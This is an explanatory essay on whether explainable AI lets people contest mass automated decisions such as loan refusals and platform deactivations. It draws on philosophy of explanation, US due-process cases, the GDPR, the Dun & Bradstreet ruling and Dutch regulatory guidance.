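# Can explainable AI make fast, mass automated decisions contestable?

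## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about individual people, with little or no human judgement in each case. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, insurers to assess claims and public agencies to allot benefits. Mass decisions are those that one system makes in thousands or more, taking a second or less for each. To contest a decision is to claim that it was wrong and demand that the decision-maker change it. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and answers for its decisions, and the affected person is the person the decision is about.

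Explainable AI is a field of computer science that develops methods for describing how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Its researchers often say that one of its main purposes is to help people challenge bad decisions. But Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) found very few technical works that examine how such a challenge would proceed, as they report in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

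### A loan application

Take a bank that scores loan applicants with a short formula:

score = income − debt − 5 × late payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the bank approves a score of 20 or more. One applicant's record shows an income of 36, a debt of 10 and two late payments. She scores 36 − 10 − 10 = 16, and the bank refuses her while she is still on the web page.

Income, debt and late payments are the features, the recorded facts about a person that the system uses as input. The formula is the model, and the 20 is the decision threshold, the score at which a refusal becomes an approval. Banks seldom write a model like this by hand. They usually train one, using software to search the records of past borrowers for a calculation that predicts well who repaid. Nobody can observe at the time of application whether this applicant will repay, so the bank has to use the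 features as a proxy. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that anyone who sets a threshold is also choosing how much error to accept. At 20 the bank will turn away some people who would have repaid, and at 25 it would turn away more of them. A refusal can therefore be wrong about a person even when every part of the system worked as the bank intended.

Anyone can check this formula by hand. A trained model, however, may combine hundreds of features in a calculation that nobody can restate in a form a person could follow. Such a model is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot trace how it gets from one to the other. Secrecy has the same effect. The Houston school district in Texas ended some teachers' contracts based on a statistical measure of academic growth, and the company that designed the measure withheld its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve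 teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had too little information to challenge the terminations. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses the case to show how a lack of information can defeat a challenge.

An explanation of one decision covers only the applicant's case. It may be an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output, here +36 for income, −10 for debt and −10 for late payments. It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. With one late payment instead of two, she would have scored 21 and the bank would have approved the loan. An explanation of the whole system covers every applicant, and would include the formula, the threshold, the bank's reasons for choosing them and how often the predictions are wrong. The UK's data protection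 regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction in *What goes into an explanation?* between outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular result, and process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governs its system.

Explaining a single decision and explaining the pattern across many decisions support different complaints. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) and asked them about a French system that scores welfare recipients for likely fraud. Some said that a household might have no case against its own result, because the agency had followed all its rules, but that an explanation of the pattern across households could show that the policy itself was bad, which would give grounds for challenging the whole system.

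### Contesting, recourse and justification

The applicant is four points short. She could earn €4,000 more, or pay off €4,000 of her debt, and apply again. This is recourse, in which she accepts that the refusal was correct and works towards a better decision in future. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by whether the person wants to change the next decision or the last one. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish them by whether the facts about the applicant change. Under recourse, she was a bad risk and becomes a good one, so the decision and the facts both change. If she contests the refusal, she claims that she was a good risk all along and that only the decision needs to change.

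Seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different information. Recourse depends on features the applicant can change, such as debt, while a discriminatory refusal tends to be based on features she cannot change, such as race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation is unlikely to serve both purposes. The interests of the bank and the applicant also differ. A bank loses little by telling people how to become better customers, but it may lose trust or face a legal claim if it gives an applicant proof of its own mistake. Advice on recourse can also mislead, because an applicant who is told only to cut her debt will probably assume that the fault is hers.

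An explanation describes how an output came about, while a justification gives reasons why a decision, or the use of the system as a whole, is right. The sum 36 − 10 − 10 completely explains the 16, but not why one late payment should count against an applicant as much as having €5,000 less income. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes factual explanations from justifications, which measure the decision against a norm.

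Huang and Grote use the word justification only for the system as a whole. They add that developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable, while the affected person has to detect the error in her own case. Proof that the model is generally reliable does not identify that error for her. A model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is wrong about five, and its overall accuracy gives those five no reason to accept their results.

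Many people use "contesting" more broadly than this. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on a discussion paper for Australia's AI ethics framework, found no consensus on what contestability is, although most submitters wanted the same processes as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. Yurrita and colleagues asked 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system that Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal holiday lets. The interviewees wanted much more than an appeal form, including conversations with officials, support from others in the same position and clarity about who was responsible. A broad definition covers all of that, as well as the argument that the city should not automate the task at all. The narrow definition has the advantage of a simple test, which is whether the decision changed after the challenge.

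### The steps of a challenge

A successful challenge in this narrow sense takes six steps.

1. The affected person learns of the decision.
2. She gets reasons for it.
3. She finds a ground, something about the decision that she can say was wrong.
4. She gathers evidence for that ground.
5. She reaches someone who is able to change the result.
6. She gets a remedy in time for it to be of use.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), by the sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, divides the early part of this sequence into naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). Most potential disputes, they argued, end at one of these steps, before any institution hears of them. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and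 asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they stopped accepting this. A refused loan applicant at least knows about the refusal, but a household inspected because of a fraud score may never learn about the score.

Under Australian administrative law, which Lyons and colleagues use as a template for algorithmic decisions, a person with standing to appeal can request a statement of the findings on the material facts, the evidence behind those findings and the reasons for the decision. "Your score was 16" falls well short of that. Even decent reasons may not enable a person to challenge the decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines a loan applicant who learns that her credit history is too thin and her debt too high for her income. She understands the refusal but can't check the data, test what result a different input would have produced, or compare her treatment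 with that of similar applicants.

A person contesting a decision does not need conclusive evidence at the outset. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they treat the first as sufficient for contesting. That seems right for a layperson challenging a bank's decision, but it shifts much of the burden to the reviewer.

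Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by algorithm would simply produce the same decision again. For the loan formula it would, because the same three inputs give 16 every time. A human reviewer who sees only the 16 could do little better. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues for guaranteeing reviewers the information they need and for a duty to respond to substantial points. It warns that without such safeguards, people learn from appeals that the process is a performance. Reviewers' powers also vary. In Australia, a merits review can replace the decision with a fresh one, while a court on judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful and can at most order the original decision-maker to decide again. Timing matters too, since a mortgage approval is of little use once the house has gone to another buyer. Felstiner and colleagues count a delay as a rejection if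 the claimant reads it as resistance.

Explanation methods mainly help with two of the six steps, getting reasons and finding a ground. They describe how the system produced its output, and the affected person may find something in that description to object to. The ICO defines explanation more broadly, to include where the data came from and whom to contact for a human review. This helps someone with a complaint, but an explanation method cannot supply a person to handle the request, so the organisation has to.

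Stewart treats a challenge as a pipeline in which failure at any stage blocks all the later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of people with a good case get through each stage they reach. After six stages, about 26 in every 100 would have a remedy (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If perfect explanations got everyone through two of those stages, getting reasons and finding a ground, the number would rise to 41 (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). That is a large gain, but most people with a good case would still have no remedy.

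Real rates will differ from step to step, and some evidence shows where challenges stall. Stewart surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and classed access to evidence as the main obstacle in 75 per cent of them. Opacity, where the person does not know why the decision went against her, was the main obstacle in only 7 per cent. These figures rely on one researcher's coding. People who never receive a reason may also never sue, so opacity could well be much more common outside the courts than in them.

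### Speed and volume

Mass decisions strain these steps in two separate ways. The first is speed, which leaves no time for thought before the decision takes effect. Nobody at the bank reads the application, and the applicant cannot respond before the refusal arrives. Best practice in Australian administration is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let her respond first. A system that decides within a second cannot do this unless the decision-maker builds in a pause.

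Volume means that there are too many cases for individual attention, which can happen without computers. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), high-volume adjudication has long strained due process, and claimants often do not know why the agency refused them, what evidence they would need or how to navigate an appeal. The French welfare system that Schmude and colleagues presented to experts covers 13 million households and flags 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. One expert feared that if the agency properly explained its decisions and let people contest them, it would be overwhelmed by requests and challenges.

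A remedy for the speed of automated decisions may not help with their volume. If the bank held back every refusal for two weeks, applicants would have time to object, but the bank would have just as many cases to review. Extra reviewers would shorten the queue, but they would not help a family whose benefit stops on the day of the decision and who must live without it until someone reads the appeal. High volume can even help people contest decisions, because a system that treats thousands of cases alike leaves patterns. Stewart notes that an outsider can verify these patterns in a way that scattered human judgements do not allow. The outsider needs access to the results to do this.

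The bank refuses the applicant in less than a second. She will need days to find her payment records and write to the bank, and whoever opens her letter will need at least a few minutes to read it, with other letters waiting. Which of the six steps can keep pace with the decisions?

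## Is each person owed reasons when one system decides thousands of cases?

Nobody can contest a refusal without some idea of the reasons for it, but giving reasons takes time or money. A bank that refuses one applicant a day can write her a letter, but a bank that refuses thousands might argue that it owes them a sound system and that explaining every result is too much to ask. Philosophers disagree about whether that argument is good enough. American courts faced an older version of this dispute more than a century ago, in two cases about property owners in Denver.

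### Why people need reasons

Vredenburgh (2022) argues influentially in *The Right to Explanation* that decision-makers owe people explanations. One of her examples is from Washington, D.C., where teachers lost their jobs partly because of scores from a complex, proprietary model and could find nobody to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

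Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would. Its burden must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject it.

She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". It consists of three abilities: to present one's interests to those who make the rules, to plan one's life so as to satisfy the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning corresponds to recourse, and holding decision-makers to account corresponds to contesting. She thinks planning depends on accountability, because it is rational to spend years qualifying for something only if one can be fairly confident that a mistake at the end would be corrected. The argument applies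 to hierarchical institutions, such as benefits agencies and mortgage lenders, that people cannot avoid because the institutions have power over them or provide goods too important to go without.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of wrongdoing may not be enough, even if it is easier to provide than an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh doubts that they would have known what to make of a "red". They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking the test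 relevant to the job.

### What the right would demand at volume

Vredenburgh acknowledges that cost could make her proposal unworkable. An explanation simple enough for a layperson may leave out what matters, while a detailed one helps only experts and people who can pay them. Tailoring an explanation to each person would avoid both problems, but she concedes that it would cost too much. She proposes giving people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free help from experts and advocates in using it.

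This is more modest than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. The bank would say that it weighs income against debt and late payments, why it thinks these predict repayment, and what borrowers generally do to qualify. The same explanation would serve every applicant. Vredenburgh argues that explaining the general method is often enough for accountability. For example, an Australian welfare system spread people's annual income evenly across the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their case.

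Knowing the general method will not expose every mistake, though. If one of the two late payments on the loan applicant's record belongs to a stranger with the same name, she can't find the error by reading the bank's rules, so she also needs to see her own data.

The free experts are harder to provide at scale than the text. Vredenburgh replies that an expert mostly needs to know how the institution works, which the expert has to learn only once, and that someone who sees many cases can spot patterns that no single applicant could. When an automated welfare system in Indiana sent people notices of "failure to cooperate", they no longer had a caseworker to call and ask which form was missing. Vredenburgh accepts that where less is at stake in each decision, the expert could be an AI system that answers questions.

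She also doesn't think that every refusal calls for reasons. American credit law requires them for each adverse decision, whereas discrimination law makes an employer justify its hiring only once there is evidence of unfairness, such as a troubling statistical pattern. She defends the difference by arguing that one credit decision has greater consequences than one employer's answer to one job application.

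### Is the standard too high?

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the reasons the argument needs. If a bank rejects a mortgage application because of the applicant's short loan history, the bank may use loan history because that shows how responsibly people handle credit, or only because it correlates with wealth. The applicant has a much stronger complaint in the second case, but she cannot tell which it is without the reasons behind the rule, and a trained model has no reasons. Taylor compares asking a model for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. The company using the model does have reasons, but Taylor notes that companies usually keep them hidden. That seems a weak objection to a duty to explain, since the duty would exist to make companies disclose them.

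Taylor's objection about the burden of scrutiny is harder to dismiss. Taking the right seriously would mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised actuaries or bank managers. Taylor grants this is no objection in itself, but it means the positive case must be very strong. She would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich, although she admits it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy.

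A related objection, which Huang and Grote associate with a 2019 paper by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, is that people apply a double standard when they demand transparency from algorithms that human decision-makers do not achieve. A loan officer, for example, may not know why an applicant struck him as unreliable. Vredenburgh can accept much of this, because her argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque software. She adds that many human decision-makers already have legal duties to explain themselves, and that software makes explanations easier to produce, so the standard for algorithms should be at least as high. The comparison with a loan officer also leaves out scale, since his hunches affect only the applicants he sees.

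Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most forms of this right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system. They find each one superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure what people want from it. They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. However, even if only one decision in a thousand were like that, a system that made a million decisions would produce a thousand of them.

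Another objection is that laypeople could not use the explanations. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting them correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the domain, and that independent institutions should vouch for the models' safety instead, as they do in medicine. Huang and Grote reply that counterfactual explanations take little computation and are easy to grasp, since children learn to reason counterfactually between the ages of about five and twelve. But they concede that seeing how a counterfactual could support a complaint often takes expertise, which brings back the expense of caseworkers. They also object that the critics' alternatives all leave the individual with no role.

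### Justifying the system or the decision

Some critics of explanation want decision-makers to justify the system as a whole. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people can trust a black box if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes benefits and harms. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. The analogy is imperfect because a patient notices when a painkiller fails, while an applicant who is refused a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it.

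Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. They imagine a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donor organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. They are right about trust, but their example is a reason to give explanations to patients who want to contest their place in the queue, since a patient needs the explanation to find out that his car counted against him.

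Others insist on reasons for each individual decision. Dishaw (2025), whose view Huang and Grote report as opposed to their own, holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. On this view, a model's overall accuracy may be a good reason for a bank to use it, but the bank must still justify refusing a particular applicant. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, likewise argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards each person, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, prefer justification to transparency, but they want an understanding of why the algorithm's decision is correct, which is close to Dishaw's demand. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*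 (2026) reaches the strictest conclusion, advising against any use of AI that largely replaces human decision-making and leaves people to check outputs, which would rule out most mass automated decisions.

How much the two sides disagree in practice depends on the model. They almost agree about the loan formula, because the published rule and the applicant's own three numbers together explain her refusal. With a black box, a general account of the system and a list of her data do not explain her result, so someone has to produce the reasons separately.

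### Hearings for individuals and rules for everyone

American constitutional law draws a related line between decisions about individuals and rules for everyone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the owners of the adjoining land for it. The owners objected in writing, and the council confirmed the charges without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the city had to let them argue their case and, where necessary, offer proof, since each charge depended on facts about a particular property. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court required no hearing when a Colorado board raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule affects more than a few people, giving everyone a direct voice is impracticable, and their protection lies in their power over those who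 make the rule.

A learned model has features of both cases. The bank applies the same calculation to everyone, as the Colorado board did, but each result depends on one person's record, as it did for the Denver landowners. If a late payment on the applicant's record is not hers, she is disputing an individual fact, and *Londoner* suggests a hearing. If she thinks late payments count for too much, she is objecting to a rule, as in *Bi-Metallic*. But suppose she missed both payments while in hospital and has never missed another. The record is accurate and the weight given to late payments may be right for most borrowers, yet the score could still be wrong about her. Neither a hearing confined to the recorded facts nor a public debate about the rule would help her.

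The political protection that Holmes relied on is also weaker here. Colorado's voters could read the board's order and vote against the officials responsible. A trained model may have no readable rule to oppose, and a bank's customers do not elect its directors. American agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and invite comments, and Vredenburgh observes that they explain why a rule is needed, because otherwise the public could say little of use. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, notes that the debate about automated decisions has nevertheless concentrated on explanations for the people affected by those decisions.

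### What volume does to the balance

Even where the law requires some procedure, a court has to decide how much. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It held that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because disability decisions relied largely on medical documents and Eldridge could recover the missed payments if he won. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure. The constitutional duty binds governments, not private banks, but the three factors are useful for thinking about both.

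A high volume of cases doesn't change what each person has at stake, unless other decision-makers use the same system. It makes the risk of error easier to measure, because thousands of similar decisions can reveal an error rate. But the Court looked at the risk across the general run of cases, and a low average can hide a high error rate for a small group. The effect of volume on the cost of a safeguard depends on whether the safeguard needs labour for each case.

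The *Mathews* test is not a formula, but a rough calculation shows the effect. Let L be the loss from a wrong refusal, r the share of refusals that a safeguard would correct, c its cost per refusal, F its fixed cost and N the number of refusals. The safeguard pays for itself when

r × L > c + F/N

Suppose a wrong refusal costs an applicant €1,000 and giving reasons would correct one refusal in 200. The benefit is then €5 per refusal. Software that writes the reasons might cost €200,000 to build and one cent per letter. That comes to about €200 per refusal for 1,000 refusals, far more than the benefit, but only €2.01 for 100,000. Half an hour with a caseworker at €40 an hour costs €20 per refusal at any volume. High volume therefore strengthens the case for safeguards that a decision-maker builds once, but not for those that need a person each time.

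The calculation has a moral limit because it adds up gains and losses across everyone, while Vredenburgh's test depends on whether each person could reasonably reject the arrangement. Someone who loses her home through a wrong decision may not accept that other people's savings make up for her loss.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not a moral concern in itself, outside special circumstances. If one employer rejects an applicant because of a meaningless quirk in its software, she can apply to the next. But when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, the quirk can shut her out of a whole field of work without good reason. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in five. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse about 3 good applicants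 in 10,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), compared with 2,000 in 10,000 if they use the same model.

Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people do not lose every time. Explanations would not prevent that, because an applicant would only hear the same reason from five lenders. Their argument still affects how much explanation each lender owes. Vredenburgh thinks personalised explanations matter less where banks have to use a variety of scoring models, and by the same reasoning they matter more where a single model decides everywhere.

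### Three possible duties

A "right to explanation" can mean at least three different duties, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

Public justification of the system requires the decision-maker to publish what the system does, why it uses these features and this threshold, and how often it is wrong and about whom. Vredenburgh's argument supports this most directly, but judging outcomes, as Taylor prefers, also requires that somebody can see them. Most of the work is the same however many cases the system decides, so high volume doesn't justify leaving it out. However, the applicant could not learn from this information that the stranger's late payment is on her record.

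Reasons on request would give her a way to find out, at a cost that depends on how many people ask. If 5 per cent of refused applicants each took up half an hour of a caseworker's time, the cost in the example above would fall from €20 to €1 per refusal. The benefit of full coverage was €5 per refusal, so the benefit would exceed the cost if those who asked included more than a fifth of the people whose refusals could be corrected this way. They might include fewer, because people ask when they already suspect something, and Behm learned of his "red" score only because a friend told him.

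A duty to give reasons for every decision would help people who never thought to ask for them. The case for this duty is strongest when a wrong refusal does serious harm, when the person was entitled to the benefit, or when every other provider uses the same model. But if a system refuses thousands of people a day, only software could write that many explanations. A false explanation could leave an applicant worse off than none, because it could lead her to argue about the wrong thing.

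## What explanation does the law require for each decision?

Between them, legislators have adopted all three duties. Australia requires a public statement about the system, EU law mostly entitles people to reasons when they ask, and American credit law requires lenders to explain every refusal. The EU rules have the widest reach, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what an explanation must contain.

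### The right to contest in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so Article 22 would cover the loan applicant's case. The article allows such decisions only where they are necessary for a contract with the person, where a law authorises them, or where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

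A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be enough. The Dutch data protection authority has published guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful. According to NL Digital Government, the guidance offers examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.

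Article 22 does not mention explanations. The main provision for them is Article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give the same information without being asked, but usually around the time they obtain the data, when there may not yet be a decision to explain.

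Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these articles gave anyone a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, part of the preamble, and recitals are not binding on their own. Partly for this reason, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, rejected the widespread claim that the regulation would create this right.

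In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a person who was refused a loan after the lender received a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Without this ruling, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would have had no duty to explain the score and the lender would not have known how the agency had calculated it.

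### What the Court requires of an explanation

The leading ruling on the content of an explanation is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not explained the assessment properly, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

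In paragraphs 55 to 58 of the judgment, the Court held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Reading Article 15 together with recital 71, it found "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced, settling the old dispute over whether that right exists.

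In paragraph 59 the Court said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 61, the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the system used. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. In paragraph 62 the Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

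The loan applicant's bank could therefore write that it had used her income, debt and late payments, and that it would have approved her with one late payment instead of two. The counterfactual alone might not be enough, since it would not tell her that income and debt mattered. Giving her the bank's formula might also satisfy the ruling, because the Court objected to complex formulas and this one has three terms. But the ruling requires the bank only to describe the principles it applied and does not require it to justify them, so she still would not learn why a late payment deducts five points.

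Under paragraph 63, the right to check personal data is separate from the right to an explanation and comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their data so that they can make sure it is correct. Someone whose record contains a stranger's late payment should therefore ask for her data as well as an explanation. The same right would let CK obtain the profile behind the operator's refusal, according to paragraph 64. Paragraph 65 treats the difference between that profile and her favourable score as part of the "logic involved", so the company would have to explain it under Article 15(1)(h).

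The ruling gives a person less help in checking whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. With those scores she could have tested whether the company had treated similar people as it claimed. The Court of Justice did not order the company to give her that list. It held that when an organisation says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that gives a false explanation breaks the law, since it has not described what it "actually applied". But CK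 had reason to suspect a false explanation only because her favourable score contradicted the refusal.

The Court also left open which counterfactual an organisation must give. In a Finnish case that the Dutch authority cites, a man learned that he would have received a loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Those counterfactuals gave him a ground for complaint. A lender might instead have told him how much more he needed to earn, which could be equally true but would have steered him towards qualifying for a loan rather than challenging the refusal. Paragraph 62 does not clearly rule out that choice.

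### When nobody can explain the model

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on a draft that tries to turn the ruling into practical instructions. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the proposal. Under the draft, organisations would have to publish a general explanation and give a specific one on request. The specific explanation would cover the data used as factors in the decision, the essential elements of the algorithm and how the data relates to the outcome. The essential elements include the weight of each factor and intermediate results such as scores.

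Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) adds that the authority recommends presenting the explanation in layers. The first would state the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data, and the second would explain the algorithm's part in the decision. In the draft, the authority discourages words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found too unclear. In its example of a useless explanation, a bank tells an applicant that it rejected him for scoring high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version names the amount of the requested loan as the most significant factor.

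How much an organisation can explain depends on the model. The class that the draft treats as easiest to explain includes small decision trees and simple formulas, which would include the loan formula. Attributions or counterfactual explanations may make larger models partly understandable. The draft mentions SHAP and LIME, two tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a result. However, it cites a study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected, so organisations may have to add further information.

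According to the draft, no technique appears good enough to explain the most opaque models, and an organisation should establish before deployment whether it will be able to explain the decisions at all. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using such models, such as large neural networks, are unlikely to meet their obligations. On this reading, a bank that cannot explain its model's decisions should not use it to refuse people automatically.

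Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, readily give reasons when asked, but the Dutch authority does not accept those reasons as an explanation. In its example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. The statement is true and supports the answer, but it does not describe how the model arrived at it. By the same reasoning, if a language model refuses a loan and then writes a sensible paragraph about debt, debt may not have caused the refusal.

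The draft seems stricter than the Court. The Court accepted that a counterfactual might suffice, and a bank can often find one without understanding its model, by changing an input and seeing whether the result changes. The authority also wants the weights and intermediate steps. Its position is still provisional, as the consultation closed on 26 May 2026 and, in its text for CPDP's workshop *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority promised guidance later in the year.

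### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some accounts when ratings stayed low. According to Hunton (2026), the authority considered that these decisions lacked meaningful human involvement, even though they cost drivers income. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

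Uber disputes important parts of this. It told Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies included human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final judgment.

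The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, and it came to almost 2 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). A fine that large gives companies a strong reason to put people back into such decisions, but it does much less for the drivers. The French regulator received their collective complaint in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so the fine came about six years later, and it does not repay the income they lost. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers is preparing a class action for compensation.

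### Changes to EU law

The EU's newer platform work directive covers this kind of case more directly, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker doesn't ask for them. If the worker requests a review, the platform must give a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.

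Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The decision must significantly affect her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be used for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

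A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those requirements, so its starting date is less clear. People may find it difficult to rely on Article 86 before December 2027 because it depends on the same high-risk list.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A customer refused by a bank could then no longer object that an employee could have made the decision. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government warned that some of the proposed amendments went beyond streamlining and threatened core principles of data protection.

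### Reasons with every refusal

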